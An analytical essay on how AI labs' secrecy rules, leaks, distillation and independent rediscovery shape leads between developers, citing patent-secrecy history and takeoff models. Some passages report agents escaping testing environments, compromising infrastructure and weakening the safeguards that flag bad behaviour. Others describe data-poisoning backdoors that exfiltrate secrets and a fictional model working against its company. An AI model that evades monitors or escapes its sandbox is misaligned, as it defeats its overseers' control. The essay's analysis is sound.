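In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) measured what happened when the American government made thousands of inventions secret. A July 1940 law let the patent office suspend a patent application and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. By June 1945 the office had issued more than 11,000 such orders, covering about one application in 25, including many on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It canceled nearly all of them on November 30, 1945. Gross excluded Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret longer.

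Officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret, and other inventors would have cited those more anyway, so a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead. Gross used the fact that most of the secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention the office made secret in 1940 could stay hidden for five years, while one from early 1945 stayed hidden for less than one. He compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, then checked whether the difference changed with the filing date.

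Among applicants without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited at least once, relative to ordinary patents. The gap came mostly from inventions that others filed three or four years after the original, and it faded after that. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

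He found no such effect for companies that did research under government contracts. They could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. This suggests that a vetted group can avoid much of the harm from secrecy if its members can tell one another what they need to know, as OpenAI's project groups came to do. But the contractors also had the government as a customer, which may be another reason they did better.

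Companies with a larger share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without research contracts. Gross can't tell whether these companies stopped inventing or only stopped filing patents, though he thinks they probably did less research. He also searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for technical words that had first appeared in wartime patents. About a tenth of the words from ordinary patents appeared there, but in 1944 and 1946 almost none of the words from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

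The policy did keep the inventions hidden. New technical words from the secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only after the orders ended in 1945.

Only part of this carries over to AI. Secrecy orders kept inventors from selling their inventions, which probably drove some of them out of a field, whereas an AI developer can sell access to a model while hiding how it works. The orders also hid inventions from other companies, but an AI developer benefits when its rivals don't build on its methods. Secrecy hurts the developer when its own researchers don't know about a method and so don't build on it. Gross's result suggests that this missing follow-on work may become apparent only years later.

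### When the delay is worth it

A leader can compare the two effects by measuring both in years of lead. If its secrecy rules slow research by 15 percent for two years, it makes 1.7 years of progress in that time and loses 0.3 years of its lead over a rival that does all its own research.

If the same rules lengthen the diffusion lag from 6 to 12 months, the leader gains at most six months on an equally equipped rival that only imitates, because that rival is never further behind than the lag. The slowdown doesn't reduce the leader's lead over this rival, which can't copy an insight before the leader finds it.

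The leader gains the half year only once, but the slowdown sets it back further every year. After two years, it has gained 0.5 years against the imitator and lost 0.3 years against the independent rival. The loss equals the gain after three years and four months, and reaches 0.6 years after four years.

Most rivals do some research and some copying. If a share w of a rival's progress comes from copying the leader, the rules change the leader's lead over that rival by roughly

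0.5w − 0.15T(1 − w)

years, where T is the number of years the rules have lasted.

| Share of the rival's progress that comes from copying | Change in lead after two years | Change in lead after four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| 25 percent | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| 50 percent | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| 75 percent | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| All | +0.50 | +0.50 |

After two years, the secrecy rules leave the developer better off against a rival that gets more than about 38 percent of its progress by copying. After four years, that threshold is about 55 percent. A developer with a local rival that works independently and a foreign rival that copies heavily could therefore gain ground on the foreign one while falling behind the local one.

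Both the 15 percent slowdown and the extra six months of lag are guesses. A lab would lose six months to an independent rival in five years if the slowdown were 10 percent, and in 20 months if it were 30 percent. The slowdown could also change once AI agents do most of the research. Six months may be too high, since compartments don't stop rivals from studying a released model, training on its answers or finding the same method themselves. If the rules added only two months to the lag, a 15 percent slowdown would cancel the gain in about 13 months.

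Strict secrecy rules therefore make most sense for a short period when the insights are worth most. Faster progress alone doesn't change the comparison, because it multiplies the value of the time gained through secrecy and the time lost to slower research by the same factor. But a fast takeoff would end sooner, so the rules would slow research for less time. A 15 percent slowdown lasting one year would lose the lab only 0.15 years.

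A developer can't put the strictest rules in place at short notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that sealed facilities and a supply of cleared staff can take years to prepare, and they advise companies that may need them to start planning now. A company could build the facilities early and impose the rules later. Aschenbrenner argues that a sudden crackdown on the eve of superintelligence would slow research much more than a gradual tightening. This is another reason to start early, though tightening gradually would slow a company's research somewhat for longer.

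Amodei encouraged other companies to compartmentalize too, saying that leaks from competitors helped Anthropic a little but were good for no one in the long run. If compartmentalizing slowed all the American labs equally, none would lose ground to another, but they would still lose ground to foreign developers that did their own research under looser rules.

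## Whether automated research inside one lab would stop the leaks

Secrecy rules slow a lab down because its researchers need to know what their colleagues have found. If AI systems did most of the research, a lab could restrict what each employee knows and still let its agents read all of one another's results, and the agents wouldn't pass those results to friends at rival companies. But automated research also leaves complete written records that a thief can copy, and rivals can use their own AI systems to find or copy the same insights.

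### How much research AI systems do now

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it estimated that coding agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked in its research organization, or about three quarters of the working hours. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

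In November OpenAI updated its figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may explain only part of the rise. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, adds that the September success rates left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

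People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge the results and decide which ideas to scale up. Very little of what the agents wrote was planning. Anyone who decides whether to use a new method in the next big training run has to know roughly what it is, so in 2026 people still learn the lab's most valuable insights.

### Staff, conversation and papers

Automation reduces leaks through people mainly by reducing how many people know each insight. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If a lab of 1,000 people made that trade and, as assumed earlier, each person had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a secret each year, the yearly chance that a secret known to everyone leaks would fall from 63 to 45 percent. With ten people directing thousands of agents, it would be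 1 percent. Modest cuts in staff therefore reduce leaks much less than handing whole projects to agents.

Agents also give researchers fewer reasons to talk to one another. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A researcher who asks an agent doesn't hear what other teams are working on, and so can't pass it on to people at other labs.

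People may also not understand what the agents find. Anthropic posted one of its 2026 proofs on a website that labels the paper "Human understanding: some parts". A researcher who only partly understands a method can't explain it to a rival from memory, but could still describe its general idea.

An automated researcher can't resign and join a competitor, so its record of failed experiments stays on the lab's servers. But the people it replaces can leave, and if a lab dismissed half its research staff early in takeoff, many of them would join rivals at about the same time. Their knowledge would go out of date quickly, because if research moved at ten times today's pace, a method learned six months ago would be as outdated as a five-year-old method is now. The lab could also move these people to other work until their knowledge had aged.

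Automation would also give labs less reason to publish. Labs publish partly because researchers want credit for their work and join employers that let them publish. A lab that uses AI agents and no longer needs to recruit many scientists can stop publishing without losing much.

### Models kept in-house

Rivals can't distill a model they can't query, which probably explains why Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5. Keeping a model in-house also prevents rivals from testing it and learning what is possible.

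A lab can use its best model for research and sell access to an older one, so that rivals can distill only the older one. If the lab waits three months before each release, distillation can't bring a rival closer than three months behind. If research moved ten times as fast as it does today, those three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

A lab that delays releasing a model loses money and whatever it would have learned from watching customers use it. The loss is smaller if the model is worth more to the lab for doing research than as a product. At the prices customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. If a lab has too few chips to serve both its customers and its researchers, it may choose its researchers.

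### Records that a thief can copy whole

When an agent does research, it writes down nearly everything it tries, so a thief who copied its records could get the failed attempts as well as the results. Anthropic described how an unreleased version of Claude found a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. After a further prompt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands. It wrote 31 million tokens in all, or roughly 125 megabytes at about four bytes per token, which an ordinary internet connection could send in seconds.

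A rival who hired a mathematician would learn the failed ideas that person remembered, but a copy of the log would give the rival all 650. Even the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on the Navier-Stokes equations would take up about 520 gigabytes, less than a fifth of the size of Kimi K3's weights.

Agents work better when they can read a lot. An agent that can read every team's results can notice when one team's training trick makes another's redundant. It could also pass information between teams that are kept separate, answering a question from the data team in minutes without showing anyone the training recipe. That would remove much of the delay that strict secrecy causes, but a spy who gained control of the agent could read everything it reads.

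Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe another attack, in which an adversary plants text in a lab's training data. The resulting model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, then collects secrets or sends them out. Security staff at frontier developers told them this is a growing concern.

Agents may also breach security without a spy. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service they trained on. EconoTimes reported in November that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. These were security breaches, not leaks of methods, but an agent that can read a lab's methods and reach the internet could publish them.

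Stolen weights become far more valuable once a model can do research, as Aschenbrenner argued. The thief could use the model to keep finding insights, at a pace limited by the thief's chips. If the lab had trained the model on its own code and documents, the thief might also be able to ask it about the lab's methods.

### Outside evaluators and faster copying

Outsiders are also beginning to work inside the labs. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluation group METR access much like its own employees'. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR. These people need to see how a lab trains and monitors its models, and some of the same organizations work with both companies. On the earlier assumption about leaks, six more people who know a secret add 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance that it gets out. That is a small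 increase at a lab of 1,000 people, but for a secret that only ten employees knew, it would be more than half the risk from the employees themselves.

A rival's agents can help it use a leaked insight, because using a stolen training recipe takes engineers and agents are beginning to do some of their work. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, which used to take people with rare experience. It puts their success rate at only 25 percent for writing code to run and serve finished models. A rival with good agents would therefore still need some engineers, as well as chips.

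### Merton on multiple discovery

A rival may also discover an insight independently, which no security rule can prevent. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent discovery by more than one person is the normal pattern in science. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Merton thought that discoveries become likely once the necessary knowledge exists and enough scientists work on the problem. He argued that in many apparent exceptions, someone else was close to the answer and stopped on hearing the news.

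Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries that more than one person or group had made independently. Two had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and nine in two. In about a fifth of the cases the discoveries came within a single year, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart. So a lab may keep a secret long enough to matter even if others are bound to find it eventually.

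The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone could produce numbers like Merton's. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 368 apples are chosen by no one, 368 by one person, and 264 by two or more (coincidentally the size of Merton's sample). Of those 264, about 184 are chosen by exactly two people and 61 by three, close to Merton's 179 and 51.

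Price's model compares researchers to people reaching at random for apples, which stand for discoveries. If 1,000 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples, 42 percent of the apples found have more than one finder. If 3,000 people reach for the same apples, the share rises to 84 percent. Automated research could multiply the number of searchers in this way, which would make exclusive discoveries rare. But each discovery in AI also opens new questions, and if the number of apples triples too, the share stays at 42 percent.

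AI models from different labs may also try similar ideas in a similar order, because they learn from much the same text. That would make it more common for labs to make the same discoveries independently, and would leave the same hard ones for later. A lab whose model is much stronger than the others might then be the only one to make the hard discoveries.

### Two labs refute the same hypothesis

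In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic made the same famous discovery about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem asks whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. With n variables, there are 2^n assignments to check. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the work must grow exponentially with n, so shortcuts could reduce the exponent by at most a constant factor. Many results in computer science depended on this hypothesis.

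OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26. Anthropic posted its own late the same day, California time. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

The two results are very similar. Both algorithms make no random choices, and both count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Neither is useful in practice. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm checks every assignment unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables, far more than any computer could store.

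Anthropic described the discoveries as independent and concurrent, and Самойлова (2026) reported them that way in Russia in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*. The dates support this. Anthropic's model had the algorithm ten days before OpenAI announced anything, and OpenAI announced first, so neither could have used the other's published proof.

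Independence is harder to establish than copying, though. Someone at one lab may have heard that the other was working on the hypothesis, and the proof would not show it. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, describes similar rumors about OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof the month before, which OpenAI denied. The labs also share the mathematical literature and many former colleagues, so the methods for building both models come partly from the same sources. Merton would have expected both labs to make the same discovery under those conditions.

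Rediscovery of a published result would be weaker evidence. OpenAI lists "independent rediscovery of known results" among its examples of GPT-5's contributions to science, but a model trained on most published papers may be recalling a result rather than rediscovering it. Neither model could have recalled a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because nobody had published one.

Access to the same model makes rediscovery even easier. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that in July 2026 a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers at the University of California each proved the same result with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, though they used the model in different ways. A developer that sells its research model therefore gives its competitors a good chance of finding whatever the model can find. It can avoid this by keeping the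 model in-house.

### Cryptography, and the value of knowing that something is possible

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the two labs found the same weaknesses, or whether either lab had heard about the other's work before finishing its own. The case is good evidence that the two labs reached similar abilities at about the same time, but weaker evidence that they found the same weaknesses.

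Both labs also moved up their own switch to newer cryptography to the first half of 2027. This suggests they expect others to find the weaknesses soon, whatever the labs keep secret.

The announcement itself may speed this up. In July, Anthropic's researchers used Claude to find flaws in other cryptographic systems and published their prompts. In one, which Willison (2026) reproduces, a researcher complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". A rival can now truthfully tell its own agents that a solution exists. The rival would still have to guess where to look, but the Claude model that failed with 650 ideas got its result after someone told it to try again.

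### From proofs to training methods

Mathematics is unusually easy to rediscover automatically, because a computer can check a proof at almost no cost. Even at a high price of $100 per million tokens, the 14 million tokens that Anthropic's model wrote would cost $1,400. Any well-funded lab with a strong enough model could make thousands of such attempts.

Training methods are more expensive to test. Suppose an agent has 650 ideas for making training more efficient and each needs a $500,000 experiment. Testing them all would cost $325 million. But Barnett estimates that many published insights needed no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips at first. If a test uses eight of those chips for a week at $3 per chip per hour, it costs about $4,000, and testing all 650 ideas costs about $2.6 million, which dozens of companies could afford.

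A method is therefore easier to rediscover if its benefits appear in small models. Rivals with agents should find such methods quickly, but only a rival with many chips is likely to find one that, like the transformer, helps mainly at scale. In its September report, OpenAI calls compute a gating factor for research and expects it to matter more as agents remove other obstacles.

DeepSeek's early work on reinforcement learning suggests that labs have already found training methods in parallel, without much automation. They run similar designs on similar chips and try to improve the same scores, so they keep running into the same problems. This evidence suggests that labs would still rediscover each other's methods, though probably more slowly than rediscovery happens in mathematics, and perhaps much more slowly for methods that need huge models.

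### A takeoff in secret

Some people worry about a secret intelligence explosion, in which a lab goes through takeoff without anyone outside knowing. Rivals would then not even learn that a takeoff is possible.

The lab would have several motives for secrecy. It might fear that rivals would race harder if they knew, that a foreign government would steal the model, or that its own government would shut it down or take it over. It would also need customers less, because the best use of its model would be research.

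Automated research might stop leaks because AI agents are easier to monitor and control than people. A secret project with human staff has to restrict travel, read messages and question people about their loyalty, and few scientists would accept this for years. Agents work entirely on the lab's computers, where managers can log every word they write, erase their memories afterward and assign them to a project without explaining its purpose. A few trusted scientists could then direct the whole effort, and the rest of the staff might not know how fast it was going.

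These controls can disrupt research, and they don't always work. After the July incident, OpenAI moved its agents into a more restricted environment, and the computing power it used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adjusted. In October it reported that two internal agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad behavior, according to EconoTimes. Without reliable monitoring, a lab can't be sure that its agents won't leak its secrets.

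Skeptics reply that the rest of the project would be too big to hide. It would need enormous data centers, which satellites can photograph, and billions of dollars from investors, who usually want to see products and users. Foreign spies would probably notice it, and employees would talk. Publicly traded companies also have to disclose a lot about their business. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, disclosed a lot about their spending when they listed.

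Each of these objections has an answer, though some answers are weak. A data center running research agents looks the same from above as one serving customers, and the lab would have built it before takeoff began. The lab could pay its bills by selling weaker models. People might not believe an employee who announced that takeoff had started, because so many others have exaggerated AI's abilities. If takeoff lasted only a few months, the lab would not have to keep quiet for long. But a lab with thousands of employees and investors would struggle to explain why its public models had stopped improving, and a sudden end to releases would be a clue that takeoff had begun.

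For the moment, the leading labs are moving toward more disclosure. OpenAI has proposed that the law require companies to report their progress toward AI that improves itself. But it gave no date for its next update, and a voluntary practice could end when it mattered most. Evaluators with staff-like access are a stronger check. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. OpenAI can ask its evaluators to delay publication. Under terms like these, a lab could keep its methods confidential but couldn't hide for long that takeoff had begun.

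So a completely secret takeoff looks unlikely. Rivals would more plausibly know that a lab was speeding up, and perhaps roughly how fast, but not which methods it was using.

### Whether the lag shrinks as fast as progress speeds up

If research runs ten times faster, a six-month diffusion lag has to shrink to about 18 days for the gap between leader and follower to stay as it is. A simple model shows when it might. Suppose a rival gets hold of any given insight through leaks at an average rate of once a year, and through its own research at the same rate. The two together give a rate of two a year, so the average lag is half a year. Now let the leader's research speed up tenfold:

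| Rival's own research | Leaks | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | None | 12 months |
| Today's pace | As today | 6 months |
| Three times faster | None | 4 months |
| Ten times faster | None | 37 days |
| Ten times faster | As today | 33 days |
| Ten times faster | Ten times faster | 18 days |

If the rival's research speeds up as much as the leader's, stopping every leak adds only four days to the lag. If the rival's research doesn't speed up, the lag stays at six months or more, and the leader gains at least five years' worth of progress at today's pace. The lead therefore depends much more on how soon rivals automate their own research than on how well the leader keeps its secrets.

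This conclusion weakens if leaks matter more today than the model assumes. Suppose nine tenths of what a rival learns now comes from leaks and a tenth from its own research. With both sides doing research ten times faster, the rival would lag by about three months if leaks continued at today's rate and six months if they stopped. A lab that automated its research and closed its leaks would then gain a great deal.

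The last row of the table requires leaks to speed up tenfold, but automation would strengthen some kinds of leak and weaken others. Job moves, conversations and papers would spread fewer insights, and they happen at a human pace anyway. Distillation can keep up with new models, but only those the leader releases. Theft could speed up most, since a spy who already has access to the leader's logs can copy each insight on the day an agent writes it down. If the leader protected its computers well and kept its best models in-house, leaks would probably fall behind the pace of progress, and a rival would get most of its insights from its own agents.

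The 2026 cases suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough to find many of the same things. Most other developers have fewer chips and weaker models, so they would find less on their own and could fall further behind the two leaders, even if the leaders stayed level with each other.

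## How takeoff models and scenarios treat the spread of ideas

Anyone who forecasts a takeoff must assume how fast insights pass between developers. Some forecasters treat all the world's developers as a single research effort, so each insight reaches all of them immediately. Others follow one company and ignore its rivals, or describe a scenario in which spies take its methods abroad. The assumption affects both the speed of takeoff and who is ahead when it ends.

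### Davidson's single pool of knowledge

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built one of the most detailed early models of takeoff. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. He works mostly from world totals. Roughly, the compute in the largest training run is

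world output × share spent on AI compute × computation per dollar × share of the world's AI compute in the largest run

Davidson's takeoff model multiplies computing power by a single number for the quality of algorithms, which is the same for every developer. A leader can differ from the others only in its share of the chips, so in the model, algorithmic insights reach every developer without delay.

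The key quantity for software is r, the number of times its efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If r is above 1 and AI systems do the research, progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson's best guess for the starting value of r was about 3. He put the chance of this acceleration at around 85 percent. He thought it might improve software 100,000-fold before slowing, though he didn't trust any of the evidence for that figure.

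A company's software improves much more slowly if the company can't use other developers' new research. Suppose software efficiency grows with the cube of cumulative research, everyone starts from the same public knowledge, and one company does a fifth of all new research. When the world has doubled its cumulative research, software built on everyone's work is 2^3, or 8, times as efficient as at the start. The company using only its own new research has 1.2 times the starting stock, so its software is 1.2^3, or about 1.7, times as efficient. The difference shrinks if one company's AI systems come to do most of the world's research.

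Davidson discussed who would be ahead separately from his equations. Like Bostrom, he thought a faster takeoff made a decisive strategic advantage more likely, because it leaves less time for progress to spread. He put the probability of a takeoff in under three years at roughly 50 percent, and in under three months at about 10 percent.

Insights matter even more in his later work on software-driven takeoff. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from ordinary improvements in AI software that feed back into further improvements, with no sudden jump. It warns that measures of computing power would soon become outdated for the leading developers, and that governments would have to monitor the companies' research. In such a takeoff, a leaked insight would be worth more than in one that also depends on new chips.

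### Developers on a fixed budget

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, also treat algorithmic progress as shared. They compare a leader whose spending on compute keeps rising with a "meek" developer whose spending stays the same. Each year better hardware multiplies both developers' effective compute by g_h, and better algorithms multiply it by g_a. Rising investment multiplies the leader's by a further g_i. After t years, starting from C₀, they have

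meek developer: C₀ × (g_a × g_h)^t

leader: C₀ × (g_i × g_a × g_h)^t

In Fogelson and colleagues' model, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows forever. They prove that the gap in ability still closes eventually on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if ability grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

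For example, suppose shared progress is fourfold a year and investment gives the leader another fivefold. Suppose also that halving the error rate takes 90 times as much compute, a figure the paper derives from scaling laws. Both models start by getting 10 percent of the steps in a task wrong. The difference between their error rates peaks at almost 3 percentage points after three years and falls to about 0.1 points after twenty. But the length of task a model can finish grows roughly in inverse proportion to its error rate, so the leader can do tasks 3.5 times as long after five years and about 140 times as long after twenty.

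Fogelson and colleagues admit that full sharing is a simplification, since a frontier company may keep its innovations to itself. They argue that their result still holds in the long run as long as shared algorithmic progress doesn't stop entirely. By their own definition, cheaper hardware alone would be enough. The wait could be very long, though. Suppose a follower has a hundredth of the leader's effective compute, hardware improves 1.3-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold:

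| Algorithmic progress that reaches the follower, counted in doublings | Follower's yearly gain | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9-fold | 3.4 years |
| Half | 2.3-fold | 5.7 years |
| None | 1.3-fold | 18 years |

If test scores take 18 years to converge and takeoff lasts two years, a follower won't catch up before takeoff ends. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also can't handle rewards that depend on who ranks first. A decisive strategic advantage is such a reward, so their proof that test scores converge doesn't rule one out.

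### A six-month lead and a stolen model

*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its competitors by 3 to 9 months. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has 12 percent of the world's AI compute. Chinese spies have been copying OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets all along.

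In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal a whole model, Agent-2, from the leading US developer, OpenBrain, in February 2027. They use an insider's login to copy about 4 percent of the weights from each of some 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. By August, the Chinese developer DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. That month, AI systems speed up algorithmic research 25-fold at OpenBrain and tenfold at DeepCent. DeepCent's speedup is smaller mainly because it has fewer chips.

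The theft shortens OpenBrain's calendar lead over DeepCent, but its lead in ideas at least doubles. In mid-2026, OpenBrain's research runs at about 1.5 times the normal speed, so its six-month lead equals around nine months of ordinary progress. In the summer of 2027 the lead is two months, which equals 20 months of ordinary progress at June's tenfold speed and 50 at August's 25-fold speed.

OpenBrain's American rivals do worse than DeepCent. In July they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, even though some of their employees live with OpenBrain employees. In this scenario, a stolen model helps a developer more than years of gossip. Russia also steals algorithmic secrets, but has no AI project strong enough to make much use of them.

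In AI 2027, the size of OpenBrain's lead affects how much risk it takes. In September its safety team asks to stop using its newest system, Agent-4, after finding signs that it is working against the company. Managers object that DeepCent is only two months behind. If the theft had failed, they could have paused for longer without losing first place. In one of the two endings, China's AI remains less capable and has less compute, so the United States can offer it a deal on favorable terms.

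Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who ran about 25 tabletop exercises, estimated these leads by judgment rather than with an equation. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

### How long the secrets stay exposed

Dean (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, explains its spying assumptions in *Security Forecast*, which applies RAND's five security levels to weights and secrets separately. A company meets a given level for secrets if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping an attacker of the corresponding strength from stealing one of the month's ten most valuable kilobytes of secrets.

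Dean expected about 2,000 OpenBrain employees to know a substantial part of each month's main secrets through 2026, falling to 200 and then 100 during 2027 as AI systems replaced researchers. He first assumed that 0.5 percent of them would pass secrets to China, roughly the rate of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. He raised the figure to 1 percent for 2026, which would mean about 20 leakers at OpenBrain that year.

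If each person has a 1 percent chance of being a leaker, cutting a group from 200 people to 100 only lowers the chance that it contains at least one leaker from 87 percent to 63 percent. In the scenario, the American government catches the last Chinese spy in August 2027 by wiretapping employees. But Dean didn't expect OpenBrain's secrets to be safe from a top-priority state operation until 2028, after the scenario's takeoff has produced superintelligence.

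The forecast is based on polls at security workshops and Dean's own guesses. It also leaves out distillation, so it probably understates how much rivals would learn once OpenBrain sold access to its strongest models.

### Following one company

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a more detailed quantitative model in late 2025. It forecasts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research, and it put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The model follows a single leading project and leaves out its rivals. The project's insights don't leak, and the model doesn't explicitly include learning from anyone else.

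A takeoff model could exaggerate the speed of takeoff if it assumes that automating research speeds up all of a leader's progress. A leader also learns from its rivals, and that part of its progress won't necessarily speed up. If 30 percent of its insights come from outside and continue to arrive at today's pace, a tenfold speed-up of its own work makes its total progress 0.7 × 10 + 0.3, or 7.3 times as fast. The reduction is modest unless the leader depends heavily on others.

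### Sharing research on purpose

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan in which the leading AI developers share their secrets. The plan is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the method as slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. An 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, lists a ban on rapid takeoffs driven by automated research among the plan's principles.

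The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would have companies do frontier research in special datacenters that both governments monitor. Almost all code, experiments and AI reasoning would be open to the public, and anyone could buy computing time there and work with the same access as the companies' researchers. The model weights, much of the training data and some settings would stay inside. A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would help protect them. At that rate, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 32 days to copy, but a page of notes would take a few thousandths of a second.

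The plan's authors made "very rough" guesses at how much algorithmic progress would reach secret projects under this arrangement and two stricter ones. If their percentages apply to progress counted in doublings, it is possible to work out what a secret project would gain while the open projects improved their algorithms 100-fold:

| Arrangement | Who can see the research | Share that leaks | Secret project's gain |
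|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public | 67% | 22-fold |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors, who publish redacted reports | 47% | 8.7-fold |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave or send information out | 14% | 1.9-fold |

Some progress doesn't leak even under full openness because it comes from large datasets. This share may be larger than the table implies. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, better data supplied about two thirds of the doublings, so if none of that data had leaked, only about a third of the doublings would have. But methods for making good data do leak. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its members are not security experts.

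The group accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Outside scientists could check companies' safety claims, which officials would otherwise have to take largely on trust. The group's main protection against secret projects is to slow the discovery of new algorithms, so that there is less to leak.

Openness should also weaken the incentive to race. Many researchers want AI systems to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can check it for signs of bad intentions. A company might gain an advantage by training a model to reason in a form nobody can read, and each company fears that a rival will do so first. If every company could copy the method immediately, none would gain much by developing it.

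Lawfare reports that the group calls its approach "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might unfold. This can expose a missing step, but it can't show that the leading companies or the American government would agree to the plan. The group expects many of them to oppose it.

### When rivals can see how close the race is

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a less hopeful conclusion about openness in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins the race, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

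Suppose two teams both know that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ, for an expected payoff below s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of (1 − e)s. The follower stays back if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e.

When the hostility between teams, e, is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If leaked insights cut the lead to 0.2, the chance rises to 80 percent. Leaks do less harm when the teams are less hostile. At e = 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for the leader to take every precaution.

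News about progress can increase the danger even if no methods leak. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, e is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Each then chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both capabilities become public, the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent, because the average lead is only one third. Knowing both capabilities makes the leading team more careful only when that team is more than 0.5 ahead, which happens in a quarter of cases.

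In this model, the openness in *AI 2040* looks dangerous because it would shrink the leads and show everyone how small they were. The plan avoids this only if the two governments set and enforce safety rules, so that companies could no longer choose a low s. Armstrong and his colleagues assumed that nobody could impose such rules, that the first team to finish wins everything, and that capabilities stay fixed during the race. Still, without an enforceable agreement, their result is a good reason to doubt that sharing algorithms would calm a race.

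### Comparing the assumptions with recorded lags

| Model | How insights reach rivals | Assumed value | What happens if it changes |
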